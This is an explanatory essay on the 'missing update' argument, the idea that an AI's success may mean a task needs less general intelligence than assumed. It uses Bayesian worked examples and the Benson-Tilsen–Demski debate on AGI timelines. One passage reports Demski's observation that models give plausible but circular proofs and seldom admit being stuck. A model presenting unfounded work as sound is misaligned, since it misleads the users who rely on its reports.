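# The "missing update" argument: when an AI's success shows that a task needs less general intelligence than assumed

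## What the argument says and where it comes from

When an AI system does something that seemed to need general intelligence, observers tend to conclude that the system is more intelligent than they had believed. According to the "missing update" argument, they mostly forget another possible conclusion, that the task takes less general intelligence than they had believed. Intelligence is general here to the extent that a system can learn and solve problems unlike the ones in its training.

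Someone who writes well about category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them, can almost always use it too. She can recognise one of its structures in a field where nobody has pointed it out to her, and she has a sense of which facts still hold when an object loses a property. A language model may write the same sentences without being able to do either. As Stephen Wolfram explains in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023), a language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing the next word. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, its training data.

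The category theory case comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the danger that AI poses to human survival. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, July 2023) discusses the missing update in four sentences at the end of a list of remarks on language models. Benson-Tilsen wrote that when people see impressive behaviour from language models, they rightly update (change their beliefs in light of evidence) towards thinking that somebody has built a surprisingly general thing. He argued that they should also update towards thinking that the behaviour does "not require as much general intelligence as we thought."

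Benson-Tilsen says "rightly" because he thinks the models really are more general than anyone had reason to expect, which separates him from people who dismiss them altogether. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) describes the two camps that have dominated the debate. One holds that language models are "stochastic parrots" that string together statistically likely text. The other holds that reasoning emerges as the models grow, and some of its members have seen "sparks of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The paper finds both views inadequate, because the models solve problems that they cannot have memorised but fail at others that any person finds trivial. Benson-Tilsen had taken a similar middle position two years earlier, and had also concluded that the tasks the models succeed at need less general intelligence than assumed.

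### From a performance to the abilities behind it

Category theory is a good example because, when the writer is a person, correct writing about it is strong evidence of understanding. Hardly anyone can produce page after page of it without having worked with the objects, so a reader credits the writer with the rest of the understanding, which Benson-Tilsen calls an "intuitive physics" of the mathematics. The reader is making what we can call the performance-to-ability inference, concluding from a success that whoever succeeded has the other abilities that a person with that success would have.

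Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, describes running into the limits of this inference in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a dialogue with Benson-Tilsen. He used a language model as an interactive textbook on category theory, double-checked everything, and found no flaws in its explanations. But when he asked something a little unlike the textbook questions, the model made basic mistakes. He compares it to a student who has memorised the book and done none of the exercises. Such students exist, so the inference can fail for people too, but teachers know about them and set questions to catch them. Demski's account is one user's experience, and he had not tried the same conversation with reasoning models, the newer kind that work through a problem in steps before answering. His account illustrates the gap but doesn't show how wide it is in current systems.

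Benson-Tilsen calls the inference broken for language models because developers optimise them for tasks that are quick, can be scored clearly and have plenty of examples of good performance. The things he regards as better signs of understanding take a long time, are hard to score and offer few examples to learn from. They are also harder to talk about, so they get left out of the discussion.

In a person, writing fluently about a subject and being able to use its ideas elsewhere both come from years spent learning it, so each is good evidence of the other. A language model is trained directly to produce the right sentences, and any internal process that does so will suffice. Given enough examples, there may be processes that get the sentences right and do little else. This account of training doesn't show how often that happens, and getting a great many different sentences right might require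 much of the broader ability.

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of scored tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems, add to the problem. Their tasks generally have to be short and clearly scorable, so most measurements cover the kinds of tasks on which training works best. *large language models are general but not that general*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows the same problem from the developers' side. When a leading laboratory wants a model to do well at something specific, such as coding in a particular programming language, its researchers may have to laboriously find or generate data for it, whereas an experienced human programmer would start with the manual.

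The broken inference may also explain why text impresses people more than pictures do. Benson-Tilsen considers image generators such as Stable Diffusion comparable to language models, "vaguely speaking". But people were used to seeing nature and computers produce intricate images, while they had only seen minds produce intricate prose.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, described the same mistake well before ChatGPT. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) distinguished performance, what a machine demonstrably does, from competence, the wider ability that a person who did the same thing would have. A program of that time could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it was useless for showing a robot where to reach to pick the baby up, and it might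 have given the same label to a collage of baby parts.

*The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) lists confusing performance with competence as one of its seven errors. If a person tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume she can also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old could play. Brooks pointed out that the image-labelling systems of 2017 could not answer such questions, yet people who heard about the labels credited the systems with this wider knowledge too. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, includes this error among the four of Brooks's seven most relevant to the current excitement about AI.

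Today's chatbots easily answer the Frisbee questions. That doesn't make Brooks wrong about the systems of 2017, but it should worry anyone who relies on his distinction, because the abilities they treat as signs of real competence may turn out to be learnable from enough text. Brooks also doesn't make the missing update. He concludes that the machines are "incredibly narrow" but draws no conclusion about what labelling a photograph requires. Wolfram came closer in February 2023, five months before Benson-Tilsen's essay, when he reasoned that a neural network can write an essay because essay-writing is a computationally shallower problem than people had thought. Both men revised their opinion of the task, though Wolfram considered the computation it requires and Benson-Tilsen the general intelligence.

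### Three conclusions from one surprise

Suppose you expected that no machine would write a good sonnet for decades, and then a model writes one. You might conclude that the model is more general than you thought, or that sonnets require less generality than you thought. You might also conclude that general intelligence is easier to build than you thought, since a fairly simple recipe (predicting the next word, trained on a great deal of text) has got this far. All three conclusions can be true, since the first is about a particular system, the second is about a kind of task, and the third is about how hard general intelligence is to build.

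The sonnet shows only that the system has at least as much generality as the task requires, meaning the least generality with which anything could do the task. If you had placed the system below that level, you have to raise your estimate of the system or lower your estimate of the requirement, and you can't tell which from the success alone. How far each estimate should move depends on how sure you were of it beforehand.

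Other evidence can help show which estimate was wrong. If a model writes correct category theory but cannot use it on a new problem, then writing it didn't require being able to use it, and the estimate of the task was wrong. If tests show that the model can use it, the estimate of the system was wrong, and the estimate of the task needs much less revision. The missing update argument therefore depends on the claim that the inference from performance to ability fails. This is an empirical claim about particular systems, and it could be true of a 2023 model but not its successor, or true in mathematics but not in programming.

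Most of the disagreement over timelines (forecasts of when AGI will arrive) is about whether general intelligence is easier to build than people thought. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Benson-Tilsen reconstructs the reasoning as he hears it from people who expect AGI soon. They argue that AI systems keep performing new tasks, and that although the systems may still do much worse on truly novel ones, current research will soon fix this because the list of tasks has kept growing. He asks what justifies the last step, and admits that the missing premise may differ from person to person.

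In the comments under *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he wrote that if he redid the essay, he would add an example about search engines for people who extrapolate from a category as vague as "has capabilities". Before search engines, a computer could not give you a poem. Afterwards, a few keystrokes would bring up one as good as those of Billy Collins, a former US poet laureate. Someone who looked only at the screen, and didn't know that a human had written the poem or that search is a particular kind of task, would have recorded a huge jump in what computers can do and concluded that they had learned to produce poetry, when they still could not write any.

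The example shows that a system's list of outputs can grow without its general ability growing. But it is an unfair picture of language models, because a search engine returns a poem that already exists, whereas a language model composes a new one. Benson-Tilsen partly concedes this, granting that the concepts in a language model can combine in new ways and support new deductions "in some scope". The argument then depends on how wide that scope is, and we can't learn that from an analogy.

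The missing update weakens the case that general intelligence is easier to build than people thought, but doesn't refute it. If writing essays takes less general intelligence than people assumed, a machine that writes them is further from general intelligence than its essays seemed to show. But one training method produced a very wide range of abilities at once, and a person could accept the missing update for every one of them and still think that little work remains. Demski, for example, agrees with much of what Benson-Tilsen says about the shortcomings of language models, but expects AGI far sooner than he does.

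### What Benson-Tilsen means by AGI, and when he expects it

Benson-Tilsen uses "AGI" to mean something that has very large effects on the world in the same sort of way humanity has, by figuring out how to figure things out, using that to figure out a great deal, and then making powerful artefacts with the results. He notes that a fairly narrow program that only searched through arrangements of atoms, and hit on a method of atomically precise manufacturing, could also threaten human survival without being AGI in this sense. Taking over a lot of jobs wouldn't make a system AGI either. In a later comment, he said he would be surprised if AI, including its use in factories and driving, did not eliminate millions of jobs within ten years.

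His 2023 forecast gave a 3% to 10% probability of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years or so, and another 40% to 45% for the 45 years after that. These add up to between 43% and 55% by about 2080, which is consistent with his median of around 2075. He left a long tail beyond that in case civilisation collapses or AGI proves very hard to make. He disliked giving numbers at all, because a single probability combines things he had some model of with things he didn't, such as how many people will be doing original research in fifteen years. He also said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI needs, so it would be a mistake to rely on the exact figures.

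They rest on his expectation that the first AGI will come from combining significant ideas about intelligence, on the order of search or gradient descent (the method of adjusting a network little by little to reduce its errors). He claims, "though not super strongly", that humanity doesn't have enough of these ideas yet. He thinks more researchers would help only somewhat, because many of them work on scaling up and varying what already exists, and because some insights depend on earlier ones. Language models don't change his view much. He thinks their concepts are partial, fixed and mostly present in the data already, and that further training adds more partial concepts instead of reworking the old ones to fit a new case, as a person would.

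Even so, Benson-Tilsen begins a list of remarks about language models by saying that they are scary and "should somewhat shorten people's expectations about when AGI comes". The missing update limits how much people should shorten those expectations, but by itself it is no reason to expect AGI later than they did before the models appeared.

When pressed in the comments under *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he named three things that AI would not do soon and that would shift his view further if it did: invent, on its own, many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting as those of their colleagues; do insightful science on its own; or match the language models of the day with 300 times less training data. For the third, he ruled out training a small model on the internal activity of a large one, since the large one would already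 have been trained on the data.

He gave this list with some irritation, complaining that a task precise enough to bet on may happen to be well represented in the training data or surprisingly easy to do without creativity. He was making the missing update argument in advance, and the worry is fair given what happened to the Frisbee questions. But it also makes his position hard to test, because he could give the same reply after almost any success.

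## How one success should change several beliefs

If an observer assigns probabilities to her beliefs before an AI succeeds at a task, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs given new evidence, determines how much she should then revise her opinions of the system and of the task. She can't choose afterwards which one to revise. The numbers in the examples below are invented, and only the pattern matters.

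Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain system is general and an 80% chance that a certain task requires generality. (Generality comes in degrees, but this example treats it as all or nothing.) She treats the two beliefs as independent, so learning whether one is true wouldn't change her confidence in the other. She thinks a general system would succeed 90% of the time, whatever the task requires. She thinks a system that isn't general would succeed half the time if the task doesn't require generality and 1% of the time if it does. The 1% allows for flukes, such as a memorised answer.

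Then the system succeeds. To find out what she should now believe, she multiplies her earlier probability for each combination by the chance of success in that case.

| The system | The task | Probability before | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Requires generality | 8% | 90% | 7.2% |
| General | Doesn't require it | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Not general | Requires generality | 72% | 1% | 0.72% |
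| Not general | Doesn't require it | 18% | 50% | 9% |

The products add up to 18.72%, the probability she had given to a success. The two rows with a general system make up 9 of those 18.72 points, so her belief that the system is general rises from 10% to 48%. The two rows in which the task requires generality make up 7.92 points, so her belief that it does falls from 80% to 42%.

A second observer starts with the same opinion of the system but assumes that the task requires generality, so he leaves out the two rows where it doesn't. He compares a 90% chance of success if the system is general with a 1% chance if it isn't. His belief that the system is general rises from 10% to 91%, and the gap between this and her 48% is the missing update.

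It is easier to see where the gap comes from in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of success if general ÷ chance of success if not general)

Both observers start with odds of 1 to 9 that the system is general. After it succeeds, he multiplies his odds by 90. She is unsure whether the task requires generality, so she puts the chance that a system that isn't general would succeed at 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%. She therefore multiplies her odds by only 8.3. Of the 10.8%, 10 percentage points come from the possibility that the task doesn't require generality, which she had thought only 20% likely.

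Even a small doubt about whether the task requires generality changes the result. An observer who was 95% sure that it does should end up 74% sure that the system is general, and one who was 99% sure should end up at 87%. The second observer, who treated the requirement as certain, calculated correctly, and his 91% would be right if he had good grounds for that certainty. If he made a mistake, it was failing to notice, before he did the calculation, that he was relying on an opinion about the task.

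### Learning more about the system

If tests now show that the system isn't general, only the last two rows of the table remain. They contribute 0.72 and 9 points, so the belief that the task requires generality falls further, from 42% to 7%. If the tests show that the system is general, only the first two rows remain, and the belief returns to exactly 80%. A general system was equally likely to succeed whether or not the task required generality, so once the observer knows the system is general, its success is no evidence about what the task requires.

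This pattern of reasoning is called "explaining away". *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a tropical island where several kinds of mosquito carry the same fever. If you have the fever and a test shows that one kind bit you, it becomes less likely that another kind did too. If the test rules out the first kind, the others become more likely. The paper uses "explaining away" only for the drop and calls the rise "augmentation". By that usage, the fall to 7% is augmentation, because ruling out the system's generality makes it more likely that the task was undemanding.

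Cruz and colleagues also report that people adjust their beliefs this way, but usually by less than the structure of the situation warrants. If that holds for opinions about AI as well as for mosquito bites, people will keep overestimating what a task requires even after learning that the system that did it isn't general.

Tests of generality are rarely conclusive, so the observer will usually end up somewhere between 7% and 80%. If g is her current belief that the system is general, her belief that the task requires generality is:

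80% × g + 7.4% × (1 − g)

Suppose the task was to explain category theory, and the system then gets a slightly unusual question wrong, as happened to Demski. If a general system would fail such a question 10% of the time and any other system 80% of the time, her belief that the system is general drops from 48% back to its original 10%. The failure cancels out the success as evidence about the system. But her belief that writing the explanations requires generality drops to 15%, much lower than before the success.

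### Dividing a surprise between ability and difficulty

The same reasoning works when ability and difficulty are matters of degree. Suppose the observer has a best guess about the system's ability and another about the task's difficulty, on a common scale, and that her uncertainty about each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The two are again independent. She expects the system to fall short of the task by some margin, and it does better than that. Call the difference the surprise. Her two best guesses then change as follows:

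rise in ability = surprise × A² ÷ (A² + D² + N²)

fall in difficulty = surprise × D² ÷ (A² + D² + N²)

Here A and D are the standard deviations of her beliefs about ability and difficulty, which measure how unsure she was of each. N is the standard deviation of the noise, the part of any result due to luck. The formulas divide the surprise in proportion to the variances, which are the squares of these numbers.

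If A is 1, D is 2 and there is no noise, a surprise of 5 raises her estimate of the system by 1 and lowers her estimate of the task by 4. Her estimate of the task changes four times as much, although she was only twice as unsure about it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, she raises her estimate of the system by 0.6, lowers her estimate of the task by 2.2, and attributes the rest to luck. An observer who is certain about the task sets D to zero, so he attributes the whole surprise to the system and to luck.

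These formulas assume that she can see how much better the system did than expected. Often she learns only that it passed, but the surprise still divides in the same ratio. If she had expected the system to fall short by 5 and there were no noise, learning only that it passed would raise her estimate for the system by about 1.2 and lower her estimate for the task by about 4.6.

Microsoft Research uses this kind of calculation in TrueSkill, which ranks players of online games. TrueSkill keeps an average skill for each player and a degree of uncertainty about it. After an unexpected result, the winner's average goes up and the loser's goes down, and the average of the player whose skill was less certain changes more. When a newcomer beats a veteran with a long record, most of the change is therefore in the newcomer's average. To apply this to AI, we can treat the task as the losing player.

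How an observer should divide the surprise then depends on how well anyone knew the task. People had set and marked essays for centuries, but every essay writer was human and so had general intelligence. That experience showed how hard people find essays, but not whether something without general intelligence could write one. Observers should therefore have been very uncertain about the task. They should also have been very uncertain about the first language models, since nobody had seen anything like them, which is why the formula doesn't settle how much of the early surprise to attribute to the task.

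The right division of the update also changes over time. Once researchers have tested a system thoroughly, its abilities are fairly well known, so another surprising success should mostly lower the estimate of how much general intelligence the task requires. If many systems of known ability have already failed at a task, a sudden success should mostly raise the estimate of the successful system's general intelligence.

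Test theory, the statistics behind school and aptitude tests, has long dealt with the same two unknowns. In the Rasch model, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, the probability that someone passes a task depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty:

probability of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Someone whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time, and someone one unit above it passes 73% of the time. Adding 10 to both ability and difficulty leaves the probability unchanged, so you can't tell from one result whether the person is very able or the task very easy. Test designers address this by giving many tasks to many people, which lets them rank people who attempt the same tasks and rank tasks that the same people attempt. They still have to set the zero of the scale by convention.

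The model also assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for everyone. For people, this is often close enough to the truth. But a researcher who estimates difficulties from human results and then uses them to measure a language model's ability has built the inference from performance to ability into her scale. Passing a task that only the most able people pass will count as evidence of great ability, even if the task is easy for the language model for a reason unrelated to what makes it hard for people. Researchers have fitted models of this kind to the scores of AI systems, which lets them check the assumption. Difficulty in this sense also covers anything that makes people fail, including obscure knowledge and the length of the task, and only some of it reflects a need for generality.

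### Five successes instead of one

Language models succeed at many tasks. This seems to favour the view that they have general intelligence over the view that each task happened to need little of it. How strongly it does depends on whether the successes have a common explanation.

Suppose one system passes five tasks, each of which the observer thinks is 80% likely to require generality. Consider first the case where the five requirements are independent, so that learning that one task did not require generality would not change her beliefs about the others. Each success then multiplies the odds that the system is general by 8.3. Five successes multiply them by about 40,000, which raises her belief that the system is general from 10% to 99.98%. After a single success, her belief that the task requires generality falls to 42%, but after all five it is back at 80% for each task, so with enough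 independent successes there is almost no missing update left to make.

Now suppose that either all five tasks need generality or none does, and that success at one otherwise has no bearing on success at another. This time her belief that the system is general reaches 91%. The first success nearly rules out that the tasks need generality and the system lacks it. After that, she is mostly comparing a general system, which passes 90% of the time, with an ordinary system, which passes half the time if the tasks don't need generality. Each further success therefore multiplies the odds that the system is general by only about 1.8.

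Finally, suppose that a system that passes any one of the five tests is bound to pass the rest. Then the last four successes give her no new evidence, and her belief stays at 48%. This would happen if, for example, the developers had trained the system on a website that contained the questions and answers to all five tests.

Real cases will lie between these extremes, but even a modest suspicion of a common explanation greatly weakens the evidence for generality. If the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the five successes would occur together or not at all, and otherwise treats the requirements as independent, her belief in the system's generality reaches 86% instead of 99.98%. More successes of the same kind won't raise it much further, so she needs to find out whether the common explanation is true.

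For language models, the obvious candidate for a shared explanation is the training data. Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT, noticed that people who consider the models basically AGI seem to accept some version of this. When he describes something a model can't do, they tell him it wasn't in the data. If gaps in the data explain the failures, the data presumably explain many of the successes too, and a thousand successes on material the data covered might be little more evidence of general intelligence than one.

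Benson-Tilsen argues in geometric terms that current systems lack breadth, filling a lower-dimensional part of the space of possible abilities without spreading through the whole of it. Similarly, a sheet of paper, however large, takes up almost none of the room it lies in. The picture is vivid, but it's hard to say what the dimensions are or how to count them. It also assumes the point in dispute, which is whether current systems lack that breadth.

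We'd also expect a general system's successes to go together, since its generality would explain all of them. This pattern is therefore no argument against generality. Tasks that the data don't cover but that a general system should manage would help distinguish generality from data coverage as explanations, because we'd expect success on them only if the system is general.

Repeated failures are also weaker evidence when they share an explanation. In the original example, a failure would have lowered the belief that the system is general to 1% and raised the belief that the task requires generality to 89%. Decades of programs couldn't write a decent paragraph, but if they all failed because they lacked data and computing power, their failures were much weaker evidence that writing needs general intelligence than the number of attempts suggests.

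### Which assumption to blame

Philosophers of science call the general form of this problem the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Scientists can rarely test a theory by itself, because they need other assumptions, such as ones about their instruments, to derive a prediction from it. When the prediction fails, they can deduce only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. Gershman (2019) describes this as a problem of assigning credit and blame, and quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that hypotheses face observation "as a corporate body".

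The prediction that the system wouldn't manage the task was wrong. It rested on two assumptions, that the system isn't general and that the task requires generality. Bayes' rule offers a way to work out how much to lower confidence in each, and Gershman lists the philosophers Jon Dorling and Michael Strevens among those who have taken this approach.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that how much an assumption should suffer generally depends more on how well its alternatives account for the result than on how sure you were of it. He finds that the common intuition, that the less certain assumption should suffer more, is right in a simple kind of experiment where the result is equally expected on every alternative. If the observer's numbers had been like that, her 90% belief that the system isn't general would have fallen to 64%,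 and her 80% belief about the task to 29%.

His main example is the motion of the moon, which appeared to speed up slowly over the centuries. The French mathematician Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers celebrated it as a triumph. Later the English astronomer John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, so the theory disagreed with the observations after all. This hardly troubled astronomers, who kept the theory and gave up the assumption that other influences on the earth's rotation, such as friction from the tides, were too small to matter.

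Dorling shows that this was reasonable. He supposes that an astronomer of the time was 90% sure of Newton's theory and 60% sure of the assumption about the earth. After Adams's correction, belief in the theory falls only to 89.7%, while by the same formulas belief in the assumption falls to 0.3%. Belief in the theory falls so little because its serious rivals did no better. Dorling estimates that only about 2% of the belief an astronomer would have given to the rivals belonged to ones that predicted an effect of the right kind. If the astronomer instead starts 60% sure of the theory and 90% sure of the assumption, belief in the theory still falls only to 56%, while belief in the assumption falls to 7%.

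In the AI example, the success raised the observer's belief in the system's generality so much because she thought a general system would succeed 90% of the time. That figure may be too high, because a general system might lack the knowledge the task requires. A bright ten-year-old, for example, has general intelligence but couldn't write a page of category theory. If the observer gives a general system only a 30% chance of success, her belief that the system is general rises to 24% instead of 48%, and her belief that the task requires generality falls to 25%. If she puts the chance at 10.8%, the same as for a system that isn't general, the success is no evidence of generality.

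Dorling also describes results that are too good to be true. Suppose someone in an extrasensory perception laboratory guesses a thousand playing cards without an error. Believers hold that the phenomenon is delicate and depends on the subject's state of mind, so they should expect even a gifted subject to miss some. Cheating would explain the perfect score much better, and Dorling concludes that such a result would count against the believers' view. Similarly, if a general system of the expected strength would have made a few mistakes on a benchmark, a perfect score may be better evidence that the answers were in the training data than that the system has general ability.

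The worry about Benson-Tilsen's position was that if an observer can always blame the task, no evidence could prove the observer wrong. The discovery of Neptune, which Gershman also mentions, suggests that blaming an assumption is reasonable when doing so produces a claim that someone can check. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and blamed the assumption that they knew of all the planets. They worked out where an unknown planet would have to be and found it there.

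Saying that a task needs less general intelligence than assumed also commits us to testable predictions. If writing essays doesn't require generality, the system that writes them should fail at tasks that do, and it should be possible to build other systems that write good essays and can do little else. If neither turns up, this explanation becomes less plausible with each new success. In the version with one shared requirement, the observer's belief that the system isn't general falls from 52% after the first success to 9% after the fifth.

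### What happens to forecasts

To make a forecast, we need a third belief, that general intelligence is easy to build. Suppose the observer gives this a probability of 20%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the system is general if general intelligence is easy to build and a 5% chance if it's hard, which averages out to the 10% she started with.

After the success, her belief that general intelligence is easy to build rises from 20% to 37%. The second observer, who took the requirement for granted, goes to 56%. In this model, her belief can rise only because she has become more confident that the system is general. If she already knew whether it was general, she would learn nothing more from the success about how hard generality is to build. If tests later show that the system isn't general, her belief falls to 16%, below the original 20%, because one more attempt has failed to produce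 a general system.

Suppose she gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving within fifteen years if general intelligence is easy to build, and a 10% chance if it's hard. Her forecast was 16% before the success and is 21% after it, whereas the second observer's is 27%. If tests show that the system isn't general, hers falls to 15%. So a success raises the AGI forecast as long as a general system was more likely to achieve it than other systems, and the missing update reduces the increase but doesn't reverse it. The forecast will barely move for someone who was already almost sure that the system wasn't general.

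One could object that the model leaves out a direct link between what tasks require and how hard general intelligence is to build. If writing turns out to be simpler than everyone believed, the rest of thinking may be simpler too, and a lower estimate of what writing requires would itself be a reason to expect AGI sooner. Benson-Tilsen would disagree. He argues that when a language model does something that looks human, it has usually needed far more data than a person would, so language models are only weak evidence that anyone has learned to build systems that keep improving without limit. His reply is strongest where a language model needed examples of the very thing it does, and weaker where it applies what it learned in one field to another.

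A success can also affect the forecast for AGI through money and attention, regardless of how much general intelligence the task required. Benson-Tilsen says he would expect AGI later if another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse, seemed more likely, but that language models should already be able to earn a lot. Profits from a task that needs little general intelligence can therefore fund research that brings AGI nearer. He also thinks people are currently distracted, which would delay AGI if it keeps them from looking for the missing ideas.

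Some arguments for expecting AGI soon don't depend on impressive AI performances, so the missing update doesn't weaken them. Benson-Tilsen discusses one from the researcher Carl Shulman, who points out that developers have been increasing the computing power they use about four times as fast as in most of the history of AI. If AGI needs some unknown amount of computing power, they are passing through the possible amounts quickly, so the chance of reaching the required amount in any given year is unusually high. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning only if all the necessary inputs are growing. He thinks one of them, original thought about the nature of intelligence, is growing much more slowly. Someone who disagrees with him about that can make the missing update in full and still expect AGI soon.

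Evidence that a task is less likely to require generality should raise the forecast for its automation, even if it also lowers the forecast for AGI. A task that requires generality can't be automated until a general system exists, but a narrower system can automate one that doesn't. Suppose that a task that requires generality gets automated within fifteen years only if AGI arrives, and that one that doesn't has an 80% chance. With the observer's original beliefs, a 16% chance of AGI and an 80% chance that the task requires generality, the probability of automation is 29%. If the chance that the task requires generality falls to 42% and the AGI forecast stays the same, the probability of automation rises to 53%. If the AGI forecast also fell to 10%, it would still be 50%.

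A person who makes the missing update has reason to expect more automation before AGI than she did previously. Benson-Tilsen could therefore expect heavy job losses long before AGI without contradiction. To take over the work, though, an AI that passes a test must also do the job reliably and at a price someone will pay.

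## The main replies to the argument

Abram Demski accepts that something like the missing update applies to him. In 2016, he privately gave deep learning (the training of large neural networks) a 50% chance of being the right approach to AGI, and thought that if it was, the first AGI would work mainly with language. Language models still surprised him, because he had expected a machine that could converse this well to have much more "actual understanding". Yet at the start of his 2025 dialogue with Benson-Tilsen, he gave a 50% to 60% chance that AI able to do almost anything better than people can would exist by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave a less than 4% chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by then.

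### Late or absent

Demski considers a shorter and a longer scenario. In the shorter one, he says, "there's no missing update," because understanding does come with fluency, as he first expected, and his only mistake was to expect them at the same time. He compares current models to the first aeroplanes and cars, since new technologies aren't perfected straight away.

If he is right, the models' failures are weaker evidence than they seem. In the earlier calculation, a wrong answer to a slightly unusual question counted as evidence that the system isn't general, and therefore that explaining category theory doesn't require generality. But an early version of a general system might get such questions wrong too.

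Demski still needs a reason to expect the models to gain the abilities they lack. He first argued that GPT-2 wrote like a middle-school pupil, GPT-3 like a high-school pupil and GPT-4 like an undergraduate, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models learn from text written by people, so a stop near human level would not be a coincidence. Demski agreed that this invalidated the argument as he had written it.

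His better reason is that developers have already changed their training methods twice in ways that raise this limit. A model that only learns to predict text can at best do what people have written a great deal about. Chat models also learn from people's ratings of their answers, which raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model tries many lines of reasoning, and training reinforces the ones that end in a right answer. The limit is then whatever someone can test, which may be far above human performance.

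Demski also suspects that some failures are bad habits that hide an ability. When he asked models to prove new theorems, they typically gave plausible proofs that assumed what they were supposed to prove. He blamed training that pushes a model to do what the user asks and gives it little reason to admit that it is stuck.

Demski's other evidence is the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. Entrants matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. Demski would once have thought this impossible with so little data, and he infers that a larger effort might match GPT-4. Benson-Tilsen asked what the point was, since the results were so much worse than those of current models. When a commenter repeated Demski's inference, Benson-Tilsen asked whether the commenter was updating on hypothetical evidence. The question is fair, because nobody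 in the discussion could point to such an effort.

Benson-Tilsen's main answer is about the speed of recent progress. Demski had compared their disagreement to two people watching water rise behind a dam and disagreeing about the dam's height. Benson-Tilsen replied that another dam, further upstream, had recently been opening and was now fully open. The water behind it was human data, which developers have distilled into the models. This is explaining away, as in the mosquito example. Once we know that the upstream water caused the rise and that this source is exhausted, the rise is poor evidence that the water will reach the top of the dam.

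He adds that a language model's training data contain the results of mathematical discovery but very little of the process, which matters most. Mathematicians publish theorems, but they seldom write down their false starts, the ideas they briefly combined, or their small hunches about what to drop. A few, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, did write about how mathematicians think, but even the person doing the thinking is unaware of most of the process.

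This point is strong for models that learn only from human text, but weaker for reasoning models, which produce their own false starts and learn from the attempts that get past them. Benson-Tilsen thinks this kind of training still falls short because it consists of many short tasks. Evolution could favour a genetic change whose benefit took twenty years of a person's life to appear, whereas AI training mostly shapes brief stretches of thinking. Demski agrees, and also agrees that we should expect lopsided abilities as a result.

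Later results in mathematics have favoured Demski. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its internal models had found a counterexample to a conjecture the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Nobody had found a counterexample before, so the model can't have copied one. A model trained on human data can therefore go beyond what people have already worked out, although this one may have done so by combining ideas that people had written down.

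Calling a prediction late can excuse any failure unless there is a deadline. Demski sets one because he thinks growth in spending on computing power can't continue past 2030 unless something extreme happens, and may falter after 2028. If nothing extraordinary has happened by then, he will count that as evidence against deep learning as well as a reason to expect slower progress. He also says that if training runs grew 568-fold by July 2030 and nothing else changed, he would give superhuman AI at most a 10% chance of arriving by then. Most of his probability therefore depends on developers finding better methods.

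### Small steps or new ideas

Demski has his own version of the missing update, which makes him expect AGI sooner. He hadn't expected so much of the progress in AI to come from scaling up existing methods, so he now doubts that further progress needs "big, deep, once-a-century insights". This matches the conclusion in the sonnet example that general intelligence is easier to build than people thought. He thinks the choice of method has mattered less than how well it is carried out, and claims that genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by mutation and selection, do about as well as deep learning when they get similar amounts of ingenuity and computing power. His argument rests partly on this claim, but he gives no evidence for it in the dialogue.

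Benson-Tilsen expects progress to continue too, but through new ideas. In his analogy, somebody notices that the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two to four to eight, and concludes that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did keep getting more powerful, but only because people invented several other technologies.

Benson-Tilsen's underlying argument is about what to believe before looking at the evidence. He thinks AGI needs ideas that a computer doesn't contain by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. He sees no strong evidence that researchers have most of these ideas, so he thinks we should spread our probability for AGI's arrival over a long period. Demski objected that the same reasoning would seem to show that bridges are a long way off, and that a bridge becomes much more likely once people are trying to build one. Benson-Tilsen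 granted this, but said that you can't predict that the bridge will be finished within a few years without knowing what remains to be done, and that you'd want to have seen the core elements work.

Mateusz Bagiński, who attended a live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen names a shortcoming and Demski suggests a fix, but Bagiński argued that Demski should by now expect shortcomings that nobody has thought of. Demski replied that AI developers can fail to fix a shortcoming and try again as often as they like. Bagiński answered in the comments that the shortcomings may have a common source, and that fixing them one by one might not reach it in the time available.

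The distinction between common and separate explanations also applies to failures. If the remaining failures have separate causes, how quickly developers fixed earlier ones is a reasonable guide to how long the rest will take. If most of them come from one missing ability, such as forming new concepts, developers could fix a hundred of them without making progress on the cause. Demski thinks the fixes would make AI better at research, so it could help find that cause.

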